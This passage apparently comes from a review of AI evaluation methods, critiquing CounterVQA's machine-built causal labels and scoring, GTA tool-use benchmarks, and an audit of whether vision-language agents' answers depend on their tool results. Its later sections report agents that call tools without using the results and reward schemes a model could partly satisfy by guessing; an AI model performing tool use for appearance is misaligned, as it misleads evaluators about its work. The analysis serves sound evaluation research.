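The answers to the first two levels depend on a causal graph for each video. One language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, builds the graph from a written list of actions by playing four roles:

1. The observer rates how likely each pair of actions is to be causally linked and keeps the top 20%. Its prompt asks for a quick judgement from common sense and rules out deep analysis.
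2. The verifier examines one proposed link at a time. It has to imagine the case without the first action and check for common causes.
3. The critic looks for flaws in the verifier's analysis, even if the analysis seems correct.
4. The synthesizer weighs the two arguments and decides.

None of these roles involves watching the video, so the graph records which actions usually depend on which, adjusted for any details in the written list. For example, when a person opens the drawer for a spoon but takes the bowl from the counter, the graph will be right only if the list includes those details.

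Chen and colleagues had people check a sample of the graphs, and they report that roughly 90% of the links agreed with human judgement. The exact precision was 88.4%, with a recall of 96.3% and an accuracy of 85.9%. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be about 85.5% even if the sample contained no pairs that the system had correctly left unlinked. (This is approximate because the published figures may be averages over videos.) The sample must therefore have contained almost no such pairs, so the check barely tested whether the system correctly leaves pairs unlinked.

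Level 1 uses only unlinked pairs. The observer's cut leaves four fifths of the candidate pairs unlinked before they reach the verifier or the critic. If the observer rates a real dependence too low, the pair can become a level 1 question with the wrong answer. The human check gives little evidence of how often this happens.

### How errors add up along a chain

A level 2 answer depends on at least two links. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the share of chains with no false link is:

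two links: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

three links: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%

With the exact precision of 88.4%, 78% of two-link chains and 69% of three-link chains would be sound if errors were independent. Errors in the same video are probably not independent, since one misleading description can corrupt several links at once. Such clustering would leave more chains sound, up to 90% if precision is rounded to 90%. If no two errors fell on the same chain, the same rounded precision would leave 80% of two-link chains and 70% of three-link chains sound, which is not much worse than under independence.

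The selection of videos may add to the problem. Chen and colleagues kept only videos whose longest causal chain has at least three links. A false link can join two short chains into a long one, so this rule favours graphs that contain false links.

Even a chain of true links can give the wrong answer. For example, a cook drops her whisk, picks up a fork instead and beats the eggs with it. She would not have picked up the fork if she had not dropped the whisk, and with the whisk on the floor, she could not have beaten the eggs without the fork. But if she had kept hold of the whisk, she would have beaten the eggs anyway. In the terms of *Causes and Explanations*, which defines causes with structural models, causation by dependence is not transitive. The rule for writing level 2 questions is valid only if dependence is transitive, because it treats any path through the graph as a dependence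 of the last event on the first.

Wrong labels can change rankings as well as scores. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about which objects are in a picture. InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B had some of the best F1 scores on the old labels but dropped to the bottom of the ranking on the new ones.

### Neighbouring events and the mix of answers

To make sure that a video contains neighbours without a causal link, Chen and colleagues compute its adjacent non-causal density (ANCD):

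ANCD = neighbouring pairs without a causal link / all neighbouring pairs

CounterVQA keeps only videos with an ANCD of at least 0.2. A video with 11 actions has 10 neighbouring pairs, so it passes even if eight of them are linked and only two are not. If the questions about such a video covered linked and unlinked pairs in that proportion, a model that always answered that each event depended on the one before it would score 80%.

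However, the questions are not a proportional sample. The supplement to *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* includes the instructions for writing them, and those instructions largely determine the answer at each level.

| Level | Share of questions | Instruction | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% | Choose neighbouring actions with no direct link | Yes |
| 2 | 26.7% | Choose the two ends of a causal path | No |
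| 3 | 34.6% | Invent a plausible action that is absent from the video | "Often" yes |

At level 1, the order rule scores 0%, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 100%. If every level 3 answer is also "yes", that model scores 73.2% on the whole benchmark without using the videos. Chen and colleagues say level 1 tests whether a model can tell causes from coincidences and predict how a change affects the next event. But level 1 has no questions about linked pairs, so it can't test the second ability, and it tests the first only by checking whether a model recognizes coincidences.

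A model could also learn to recognise a question's level from its wording and give the usual answer for that level. Level 3 questions ask whether the video's main goal would still be completed, while the instructions for level 1 ask about a single next action. Drawing half of the level 1 questions from linked neighbours, and adding level 3 questions about actions that did happen and were necessary, would remove most of the advantage of answering this way.

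### A filter that uses captions

Chen and colleagues then had two copies of a text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, answer each candidate question from captions of the video. They kept only the questions that the copies answered correctly, which removed about 80% of the candidates.

This is a reasonable way to check that a question has an answer. The captions stand in for perfect perception, and a label is more likely to be right if a second model also reaches it. But Qwen and DeepSeek probably share many assumptions about how kitchens and bikes work, so the filter will miss mistakes that follow from those assumptions. It also doesn't remove questions that models can answer through shortcuts. Chen and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline, and answering from captions is no substitute for one.

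The 20% pass rate is surprisingly low, because two models that each guessed at random would both match the stored answer on 25% of yes/no questions. Either the marking required more than the right "yes" or "no", the models often disagreed with the stored answers, or another filter also removed questions.

The supplement describes another criterion, keeping only questions that "simpler" VLMs cannot solve. This tends to retain mislabelled questions, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. About 11% of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61% for images on which all 66 tested classifiers were marked wrong.

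The same thing can happen with yes/no questions. Suppose 20 of 100 questions have the wrong label and a VLM gives the true answer 70% of the time. It will be marked wrong on 24 of the 80 questions with right labels and 14 of the 20 with wrong ones. Keeping only the questions it is marked wrong on raises the share of wrong labels from 20% to 37%. The caption filter lowers that share, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

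Chen and colleagues report that models' accuracy is 12% lower on their questions than on those from a simpler generator, and take this as evidence that their pipeline works, but wrong labels would also lower accuracy. Two annotators did rate the new questions as harder, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.6. They also judged that 97% of the new questions correctly refer to events that occur in the video, which is puzzling because a third of the benchmark is meant to concern events that don't occur in it.

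### What written annotations add

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 46.7% when it received structured annotations along with the video. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a substantial improvement in reasoning.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's gain from annotations looks small compared with the text model's results in the caption filter. Given captions, Qwen2.5-32B, a text model of the same family and size, had correctly answered every question that passed the filter. If a VLM's main difficulty were seeing what happens, annotations should have brought Qwen2.5-VL-32B close to perfect accuracy on these questions. On CaST-Bench, by comparison, a description of the relevant evidence raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 25 points.

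Chance could explain part of the mismatch. If the text models had mostly guessed, the filter would have kept the questions they guessed correctly, and a new model would get about half of them right. The experiment may also have used different questions or settings from the main test, where Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 39.4% with video alone. In either case, the score hardly changes when the model is told what happened, so it does not mainly measure perception. It does not clearly measure causal reasoning either, since random guessing would have scored slightly higher than 46.7%.

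### Scores below chance

A coin toss scores 50% on yes/no questions, whatever the mix of answers. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues tested scored less.

| Model | Level 1 ("yes") | Level 2 ("no") | Level 3 (mostly "yes") | All | Levels 1 and 2 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.3% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 33.0% | 46.2% | 44.0% | 39.4% | 79.2 |
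| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.6% | 62.1% | 65.3% | 60.1% | 116.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after CFGPT training | 70.1% | 71.6% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 141.7 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0% | up to 100% | up to 73.2% | 100 |

The last column tests whether a model has a fixed preference for "yes" or "no". A model that says "yes" to p% of the questions on both levels scores p on level 1 and 100 − p on level 2, so its two scores add up to 100. A higher sum means the model tells the two kinds of question apart. GPT-4o's sum of 17.6 rules out any such fixed preference, if the labels follow the printed instructions.

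GPT-4o's result would be very strange under plain yes/no marking. If it had answered every question with "yes" or "no", reversing all its answers would give a score of 93.8%, far above any other model. A model can only be wrong that consistently if it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is much more likely that many of its replies did not count as a "yes" or a "no", or that the marking was faulty or required something else.

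Neither the preprint nor the supplement states the answer format or the marking rule. The stored answers include short explanations, so the marking may have compared those too. The other evidence points in several directions:

- **Refusals.** GPT-4o may often have declined to answer. But in an analysis of 681 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues put only 43 in the category "cannot infer", so refusals don't explain that model's score.
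- **Filtering.** If Qwen2.5-VL-7B was one of the "simpler" models, the designers had removed the questions it could answer, and its score had to be low. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtering text questions against a model hurts that model and its relatives most. However, most models stayed above chance even under the strongest filters, only slightly on two of the four tasks but far above it on the other two, so filtering against a Qwen model would not normally take GPT-4o to 6%.
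- **Marking.** A strict comparison with the stored explanation would lower scores at all three levels, as observed. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 9.3% after training on explanations written for this benchmark.

That last result is the most telling. Level 3 answers are mostly "yes", so a model that learned nothing from training except to say "yes" should do very well there under plain marking. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 2.7% to 4.1%. Chen and colleagues also report that it answered 98.2% of follow-up questions about whether an event had happened, such as preheating the oven. (If those questions were all about missing events, always answering "no" would score 100%.)

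Chen and colleagues conclude from GPT-4o's 6.2% that counterfactual reasoning about video remains a fundamental challenge. The score is better treated as a sign of a measurement problem. On *DMC-CF*, which also asks yes/no counterfactual questions, five newer models scored between 62% and 80%. A benchmark designer can detect this kind of problem by scoring two dummy models, one that always says "yes" and one that always says "no", and checking that their scores add up to 100%, as they must when each answer is simply marked right or wrong.

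The higher scores also call for caution. On videos of people interacting with each other, Gemini scored 57.1%, 25.0% and 40.0% on the three levels, averaging 43.8%. These scores match 4/7, 1/4, 2/5 and 7/16 after rounding, so the average may be based on only 16 questions. The trained Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on the same type of video are consistent with 44 correct answers out of 64. The models may therefore have answered different sets of questions, which would make their ranking unreliable.

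The abstract's claim that performance falls sharply on long causal chains doesn't fit the table either. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did better on chains than on neighbouring events, and the other untrained models did about equally well on both.

### What CFGPT teaches

Chen and colleagues' training method, counterfactual graph-based post-training (CFGPT), has two stages. In the first, a VLM learns from explanations that another model wrote with the annotations in view, and has to produce similar explanations from the video. In the second, it writes four answers to each question, and reinforcement learning favours those with the higher reward:

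reward = 0.5 × causal reward + 0.5 × visual reward

For the causal reward, a program picks out statements of cause and effect in the model's explanation and measures how similar they are to the links in the video's graph. For the visual reward, it compares the events mentioned in the explanation with captions of the video. Both rewards compare text with text, so a model could earn some of the visual reward by guessing what usually happens in a video about making noodles.

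The first stage raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 60.1% to 69.3%, and the second raised it to 72.6%. With reinforcement learning but without the first stage, the model reached 63.7%. When Chen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of agreement with the graph, it reached 66.3%.

The trained model's overall score is about the same as the maximum for always answering "yes", but the model didn't always answer "yes". Going by the printed instructions, it answered "yes" to 70% of level 1 questions and, if it always gave one of the two answers, to 28% of level 2 questions. For the untrained model, the figures are 55% and 38%. Training clearly taught the model to distinguish the two levels, though it may have done so from the wording or the types of action involved. The same graph shaped the rewards and supplied the labels, so the model may have learned the dependencies DeepSeek produced, including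 the mistaken ones.

The trained model's explanations in the printed examples are mixed. One question was whether a person would have finished cooking noodles without kneading the dough. The untrained model answered that kneading was essential, while the trained model's response correctly stated that nobody kneads dough in the video. Another question was whether a person in a first-aid video would have completed CPR without checking the patient's airway. The trained model correctly answered "yes", but part of its explanation was that the video doesn't show anyone monitoring the pulse, which is a different action.

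The designers split the data by video, with 569 for training, 71 for validation and 72 for testing, so the model could not memorise the test videos. It could still learn patterns common to all the questions. Training a second copy with the videos blacked out would show how much of the 12.5-point gain comes from such patterns. On NExT-QA, which also has causal questions but different authors, the first stage raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy only from 79.9% to 80.2%. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that training preserved the model's general abilities, but it is also evidence that the gain on CounterVQA mostly did not transfer.

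### The claim that CounterVQA supports

A high score on CounterVQA supports only the weakest of the five graded claims, that a model recalls common causal facts. The labels for levels 1 and 2 come largely from common sense about actions described in text, and a model with the same common sense could reproduce many of them. Answering level 3 questions properly requires checking whether an event happened, which is a step towards recognising the causal relation in a particular scene. But the answer is usually "yes", so a model can often succeed without checking. No question requires a model to infer a hidden state from the video and carry it into the imagined case, so the benchmark does not reach the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy, even though its questions are worded as counterfactuals.

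The drawer question could support the second claim if it were asked about two videos. In one, the person takes the bowl out of the drawer. In the other, the bowl is already on the counter, and the person opens the drawer, finds nothing useful and closes it. A model would have to answer "no" for the first video and "yes" for the second, and neither common sense nor the order of events would be enough to get both right.

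## What tool-use benchmarks such as GTA measure

A tool-using agent is a model that calls programs, for example to crop images, recognize text or search the web, and receives their results before it answers. On a video benchmark like CounterVQA, a model's only evidence about the scene is the clip. An agent also gets evidence from its tools, so judging its score requires checking whether the tools' results affected its answer.

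*GTA* (General Tool Agents; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses tools that really run and provides a worked solution for every task. People wrote its 229 tasks about 252 images, including photographs, menus, bills and screenshots. The 14 tools include text recognition, object counting, web search, a calculator and an image generator. Most tasks need two or three different tools, and a request must not hint at which ones. This rule excludes "Please describe the image", for example, because it points to the image-description tool.

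One of the designers' sample tasks shows a fruit. A 23-year-old woman asks how many grams of it would meet the vitamin C intake recommended in the US in 2021. The reference chain is:

1. Image description: the fruit is an orange.
2. Web search: oranges contain 53 mg of vitamin C per 100 g.
3. Web search: the recommended daily intake for women is 75 mg.
4. Calculator: 75 / 53 × 100 = 141.5, so the answer is 142 grams.

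Three annotators produced the chains by calling the tools themselves and recording every input and result. If a tool misread an image, they discarded the task. As a result, every task has a solution, but GTA rarely tests whether an agent notices a tool's mistake.

### Two modes and three measures

In step-by-step mode, the model receives the first part of the reference chain, with the results, and has to produce the next step. No tool runs, and one mistake can't spoil later steps. In end-to-end mode, the agent calls the tools itself and works with whatever they return. Papers that use GTA mostly report three measures:

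- **Tool accuracy** is, in the original paper, the share of steps at which the model picks the reference tool in step-by-step mode.
- **Answer accuracy** is the share of right final answers in end-to-end mode. It covers 172 tasks with text answers. For 156 of them, the answer must contain every required phrase and no forbidden one. For the other 16, a program measures how similar the answer is to three human ones.
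- **Code execution** is the share of the agent's programs that run without errors. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Agent Tuning*, report it because their agents call tools by writing Python code.

The remaining 57 tasks require the agent to produce an image. These tasks have a separate score, based on the instructions the agent gave the image tools and not on the image itself.

Papers define tool accuracy differently, so their scores for it are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues define it as the accuracy of "tool selection and answer summary", and *ReGRPO* (2026) defines it as the validity of tool calls.

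### Better tool choices without better answers

In Gao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini had lower tool accuracy than GPT-4o (56.1% against 63.4%) but slightly higher answer accuracy (57.69% against 57.05%). The eight answer accuracies from their own runs in that comparison all match a whole number of correct answers out of 156, the number of GTA tasks with a single right answer, so GPT-4o mini probably got 90 tasks right and GPT-4o 89. With 156 tasks, a score near 57% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a one-task difference is too small to show which model answers more accurately.

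The gap in tool accuracy could also be due to chance. The two figures match 23 and 26 out of 41 tasks, which would be a difference of three tasks. Even if they are based on all 156 tasks, the 7-point gap is within the margin of error for a difference, which is about 11 points.

The original paper has better evidence that tool accuracy and answer accuracy can diverge. GPT-4o picked the reference tool at 70.4% of 557 steps and GPT-4 at 61.4%, a gap too large to be chance. Yet GPT-4o answered 41.5% of the tasks correctly and GPT-4 46.6%. The difference in answers could be chance, but there is no sign that picking the reference tool more often helped GPT-4o. A version of Llama-2-Chat-7B trained on examples of tool use had a tool accuracy of 41.1%, against 16.3% for the original, but its answer accuracy was only 6.5%, against 4.0%.

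Wang and colleagues attribute low scores to the arguments, the inputs that a model passes to a tool. Across 16 models, argument accuracy correlated with answer accuracy more strongly than the other step-by-step measures did, and they say GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-4 because its arguments were weaker. But GPT-4o matched the reference arguments at 35.2% of steps and GPT-4 at 37.9%, a difference easily small enough to be due to chance. The correlation across models would also appear if stronger models were better at everything. Giving the models correct arguments and checking whether their answers improve would test the explanation directly.

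GPT-4's figures suggest that agents often reach the right answer through tool calls that differ from the annotators'. It got almost half the answers right, even though the average task has 2.4 tool calls and it matched the reference arguments at fewer than four steps in ten.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Wizwand's web page *Multimodal tool-use on GTA* (2026) collects published scores up to March 2026. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the listed systems, TraceR1, which predicts several steps ahead but carries out only the first before planning again.

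| Source | Model | Answer accuracy | Tool accuracy | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | 46.6% | 61.4% | not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 70.4% | not measured |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | 57.1% | 63.4% | 95.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.3% | 44.9% | 65.2% |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Qwen2-VL-7B after training on tool use | 53.9% | 64.6% | 84.3% |
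| Wizwand, 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.2% | 56.8% | 74.2% |
| Wizwand, 2026 | TraceR1, 8 billion parameters | 56.7% | 65.7% | 87.4% |
| Wizwand, 2026 | GPT-5 | 60.9% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4o by less than 4 points, or about six tasks out of 156. GPT-4o's score differs by more than 15 points between the first two papers, which used different software to connect the model to its tools, different tools and probably different sets of scored tasks. A GTA score therefore measures a model together with its set-up. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the tool that answers questions about images is GPT-4o mini. Agents that rely on it get the same visual information whichever model controls them, which may be why GPT-4o mini scored about as well as GPT-4o.

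The table has none of the flagship models of late 2026, so it can't show how much of GTA is still difficult.

### GTA-2: workflows and checkpoints

*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) kept the original tasks under the name GTA-Atomic and added GTA-Workflow, a set of longer tasks that require a finished product. The project's code page, OpenCompass' *GTA*, lists data analysis, teaching, planning, design, marketing and retrieval among the subjects.

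Such tasks have no single right answer, so the designers split each goal into smaller goals, or checkpoints, that an evaluator can verify, and split those again where necessary. For a report on a sales spreadsheet, the checkpoints might include correct totals, a readable chart and recommendations that follow from the figures. The best model completed 14.39% of the workflows, and the leading models scored below 50% on the original tasks. GPT-5's score of 60.9% comes from a different set-up. Feedback based on the checkpoints improved results, as did more advanced agent software such as Manus and OpenClaw.

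Checkpoints help to locate a failure, but averaging them can make an agent look more reliable than it is. If each task has ten checkpoints and an agent has an independent 90% chance of passing each one, its average credit is 90%, but it completes only about 35% of the tasks. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which has 300 workflow tasks, found that high partial credit can hide incomplete work.

GTA-2 also lets evaluators score closed commercial agents on their finished output alone. This is a sensible way to compare agents, but it doesn't show where the content came from. A correct total in the report could come from the spreadsheet tool or from a figure the model had already seen in the request.

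### CS-Bench: an examination without tools

*CS-Bench* (Song, Diao and colleagues, 2024) is a written examination in computer science, though its name could be mistaken for that of an agent benchmark. It has 4,838 questions in Chinese and English on data structures and algorithms, computer organisation, networks and operating systems, and involves no images or tools.

A program marks the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and GPT-4 grades the fill-in and open-ended ones against stored answers. GPT-4o scored highest on the English version, at 72.3%, compared with 26.2% for random guessing. It scored 77.0% on questions that test knowledge and 64.2% on questions that require reasoning or calculation.

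Some questions in these subjects are about causes. In operating systems, for example, a student may have to work out what happens when two programs wait for each other. But the model gets the mechanism from the question or from textbooks it has read, not from a scene. A high score therefore shows at most that a model knows common causal facts and can apply stated rules. It gives no evidence about tool use, although a model that knows a lot can skip tools more often.

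### Completing the task and using the result

Answer accuracy shows that an agent completed the task, and tool accuracy shows that it chose the same tools as the annotators. Neither shows that a tool's result made a difference to the answer. In another of GTA's sample tasks, a family of five wants to know how many days a bottle of fish oil will last. The label gives 290 capsules and a dose of one a day, so the answer is 290 / 5 = 58. The reference chain uses text recognition and a calculator. Three imaginary agents could handle it like this:

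| What the agent does | Right answer? | Reference tools? | Does the answer depend on the tool results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the label in the image itself, works out 58, then calls both tools and ignores them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asks a general image-question tool and repeats its answer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calls both tools, but text recognition returns 230, so it answers 46 | No | Yes | Yes |

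The agent with perfect scores on both measures is the only one that doesn't use its tools' results.

Training can encourage models to call tools whether or not they help. Gao and colleagues filtered their training examples to favour solutions that used the provided tools "as much as possible". They also left the final answers out of the training so that the model would call tools instead of answering from its own knowledge. This raised both answer accuracy and tool accuracy, but some of the rise in tool accuracy may reflect a habit of calling tools unnecessarily.

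### Tasks that seem to need a tool

A correct answer on GTA is good evidence of tool use when the agent takes in only text, as Llama 3 and the tested version of GPT-4 do in the original paper. Such an agent can learn what an image shows only from a tool, so if it correctly gives 58 days for the fish oil, it almost certainly relied on a tool result. A correct answer is much weaker evidence of tool use for a vision-language model that receives the image directly.

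The designers also required that search questions need a search. They accepted a question about Tsinghua University's place in a 2023 ranking, but not one about which city it is in. This rule becomes less effective as newer models learn the facts. One sample task is to say how many cores a pictured processor has. The annotators found the answer, 16, on the manufacturer's website, but a current model may well know it. A model could also answer the vitamin C question by recognising an orange, recalling two common figures and doing one division. GTA's standard prompt explicitly allows an agent to answer without tools if it already knows the answer.

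A builder can check whether a task needs tools by having a strong current model answer it several times with the images and the question but no tools. If the model correctly answers 142 grams without a search, the task doesn't require one. Most GTA answers are numbers or phrases with no options to choose from, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a multiple-choice test. But a model could easily guess a small number, such as 2, the answer to a task about boxes of eggs.

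The next check is to remove one tool at a time, because a task may need the search but not the calculator. The builder also has to make sure that no other tool can do the same job, since an agent that writes Python code can do the arithmetic without a calculator. For searches, a private web page with invented figures is safer than any public fact, because no model can have learned those figures in training.

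Removing the images can't replace these checks, because it shows whether the images matter but not whether the agent gets their content through its tools. When Gao and colleagues removed them, one trained agent's answer accuracy fell from 52.6% to 10.7%. The share of its code that ran also fell, from 80% to 20%, so broken programs may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

A benchmark should also contain tasks that need no tool, to reveal agents that call tools when they don't need to. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) includes a group of these tasks in a text-only benchmark of 4,000 requests, along with a group for which tools are optional.

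Even a task that passes every check shows only that an agent needs something from the tool. In the vitamin C task, an agent might need the search to find the recommended intake but use a remembered figure for oranges instead of the one on the page. A researcher has to change the tool's results one at a time to find out which ones the agent's answer depends on.

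## Testing whether an agent's answer depends on its tools

Planning such changes is easier with a causal graph of the agent's run. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, drew one for models that crop and enlarge parts of an image, and used it to audit six open models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues behind GTA.)

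### Two routes from the call to the answer

For a run with one tool call, the graph has arrows into three points:

- **Image and question → call.** The model decides which region to crop.
- **Image and call → result.** The tool cuts out that region and returns it.
- **Image, question, call and result → answer.** The model answers with all of these in its context.

One question in the audit asks whether a glove is made of rubber, cotton, kevlar or leather. A model could get the right answer, rubber, in three ways.

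| Path | How the model could arrive at "rubber" |
|---|---|
| Direct: image and question → answer | It recognises the glove in the full image |
| Through the result: call → result → answer | The crop shows a thin, smooth surface |
| Shortcut: call → answer | It writes that it will zoom in to confirm the glove is rubber, and having written this makes "rubber" more likely whatever the crop shows |

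All three paths can leave the same record of a tool call, a crop and a correct answer, but only the path through the result makes the answer depend on what the tool returned. The tool is a program outside the network, so a researcher can replace its result without access to the model's internals.

### Switching the tools off and replacing every result

Wang and colleagues first had each model answer every question with and without tools. They then gave it tools again but replaced every crop it requested with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same image. These two interventions give two effects:

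effect of having tools = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

effect of wrong results = accuracy with every result replaced − accuracy with real results

The table shows the scores on V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions. The last two columns concern the runs with wrong crops.

| Model | With tools | Without tools | Wrong crops | Runs that reached the call limit | Wrong crops, answer forced at the limit |
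|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | not tested |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 0% | not tested |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4% | 82.0% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 84.2% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 36.6% |

DeepEyes scores 83.3 on V* with or without tools, and wrong crops raise its score by half a point, or one question out of 191. Its accuracy on V* evidently doesn't depend on what its crops show. Thyme's scores follow a similar pattern, but this is because it made only about one tool call for every ten questions, so there were few tool results to replace.

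Mini-o3 gains 5.5 points from having tools and loses 64.2 points when the crops are wrong. The 64.2-point loss greatly overstates how much it relies on crops for information, because it can answer 82.3% of the questions without any. The wrong crops lowered its score mostly by keeping it from reaching an answer. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't match its request and called the tool again, so its average number of calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1. It used up its limit of 12 calls in 84.8% of the runs, and a run that reaches the limit without an answer counts as wrong.

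Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, requiring the model to answer when it reached the limit. The two Qwen models recovered most of their loss, but Mini-o3 still scored 36.6%, far below its score without tools. The wrong crops clearly influence Mini-o3's answers, but this doesn't show that it needs correct crops to answer well.

Pixel Reasoner's scores on another benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, are easier to interpret. It got 64.4% right with tools, 54.4% without them and 49.3% with wrong crops. Using the wrong crops removed the whole benefit of tools, as one would expect if the benefit came from what the crops showed. Mini-o3's largest gain from tools was also outside V*, on VisualProbe, where it scored 55.0% with tools and 33.7% without.

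### Replacing one result

Replacing every crop also changes the model's later calls. To isolate a single crop, Wang and colleagues stopped the run after one call, kept everything before it fixed, and compared the real crop with random ones. They measured the model's preference for the right answer by the probability gap g, which runs from −1 to 1:

g = probability of the right option − probability of the strongest wrong option

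The visual evidence gain (VEG) of a crop is then:

gain with the real crop = g after the call and the real crop − g before the call

gain with a wrong crop = g after the same call and a random crop − g before the call

VEG = gain with the real crop − gain with a wrong crop

The call is the same in both cases, so any effect of the call itself cancels out. On V*, the average gains were:

| Model | Gain with the real crop | Gain with a wrong crop | VEG | Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero |
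|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

For DeepEyes, 0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053, so 87% of the apparent benefit of a crop also appears when the crop shows the wrong place. The published differences for the other two models use unrounded figures. Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.359 to the shortcut from the call to the answer. Some of it could also come from the measurement, because the reading before the call forces the model to answer when it was about to write a call. VEG doesn't have this problem because it compares two readings taken at the same point.

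A low VEG can mean that the model did not use the crop or that it was already confident in its answer. Wang and colleagues describe a model as *saturated* when g exceeds 0.95 before the tool call, so a real crop can raise g by less than 0.05. Qwen3-VL-8B was saturated on 64% of its calls, DeepEyes on 37% and Mini-o3 on 21%. On saturated calls, the average VEG was close to zero for all three models. On the other calls, it was 0.55 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.10 for DeepEyes and 0.08 for Mini-o3.

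These last figures complicate the description of DeepEyes as "structurally inactive", because its average crop helped slightly more than Mini-o3's when the model was still unsure. The two models differ more in how the effect is spread across calls. Nearly three quarters of DeepEyes's unsaturated calls had a VEG close to zero, so its average comes from a minority of crops that mattered a lot.

VEG also measures whether a crop helped, not whether the model relied on it. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, its average VEG was −0.20, meaning the real crops pushed it towards a wrong option. Those answers depended on the crops too, but they lower the average. Researchers measuring reliance should also report the size of the effect regardless of its sign.

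### Four groups of runs

Wang and colleagues sorted the runs into four groups:

- **No call.** The model didn't use the tool.
- **Calling without looking.** The model was saturated before its first call, or none of its crops had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning.** At least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after it was saturated or used up its calls.
- **Calibrated.** All other runs, in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

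The overall accuracy gain from tools is the sum of each group's contribution, which is its share of the runs multiplied by its average gain. For example, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs were calibrated, and tools raised accuracy in those runs by 36.2 points, so that group contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. Each cell below gives a group's share of the runs on V*, followed by its contribution in points.

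| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4%, 0.0 | 72.8%, −0.5 | 0.0%, 0.0 | 7.9%, +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1%, −0.2 | 58.6%, +2.0 | 4.2%, −0.9 | 24.1%, +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2%, −0.5 | 70.7%, −0.2 | 3.1%, −0.1 | 20.9%, +7.6 | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5%, −0.3 | 34.6%, +1.9 | 9.9%, +0.6 | 45.0%, +3.3 | +5.5 |

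In every model that shows a gain, the calibrated runs account for most of it. Wang and colleagues present this as their main finding, but it follows in part from how they defined the groups. Both g and VEG depend on which answer is right, so a saturated model already strongly prefers the right option, and tools can hardly improve on that. The share of runs in each group is more informative. Over 70% of the runs of DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B fall under "calling without looking", which the definitions don't guarantee. However, that label doesn't fit every run in the group. If a model's only crop misled it, VEG is negative and the run goes into this group, even though the crop changed the model's preference.

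The text models wrote before cropping supports the grouping. In about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", the model had already committed to its final answer before the call, against 28% of the calibrated runs. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), DeepEyes inferred an answer before its first crop on 88.0% of questions, compared with 21.8% for Pixel Reasoner and 8.2% for CodeV. DeepEyes kept its early answer in 95.2% of those cases. Yet Pixel Reasoner, like DeepEyes, often responded as if the object were visible when the crop didn't contain it, so deciding early can't be the only reason models disregard their crops.

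Training may be another cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives the same credit whether or not a crop contributed to that answer. They present this as a hypothesis because testing it would require training matched models that differ only in the reward.

### Questions that only the tool makes solvable

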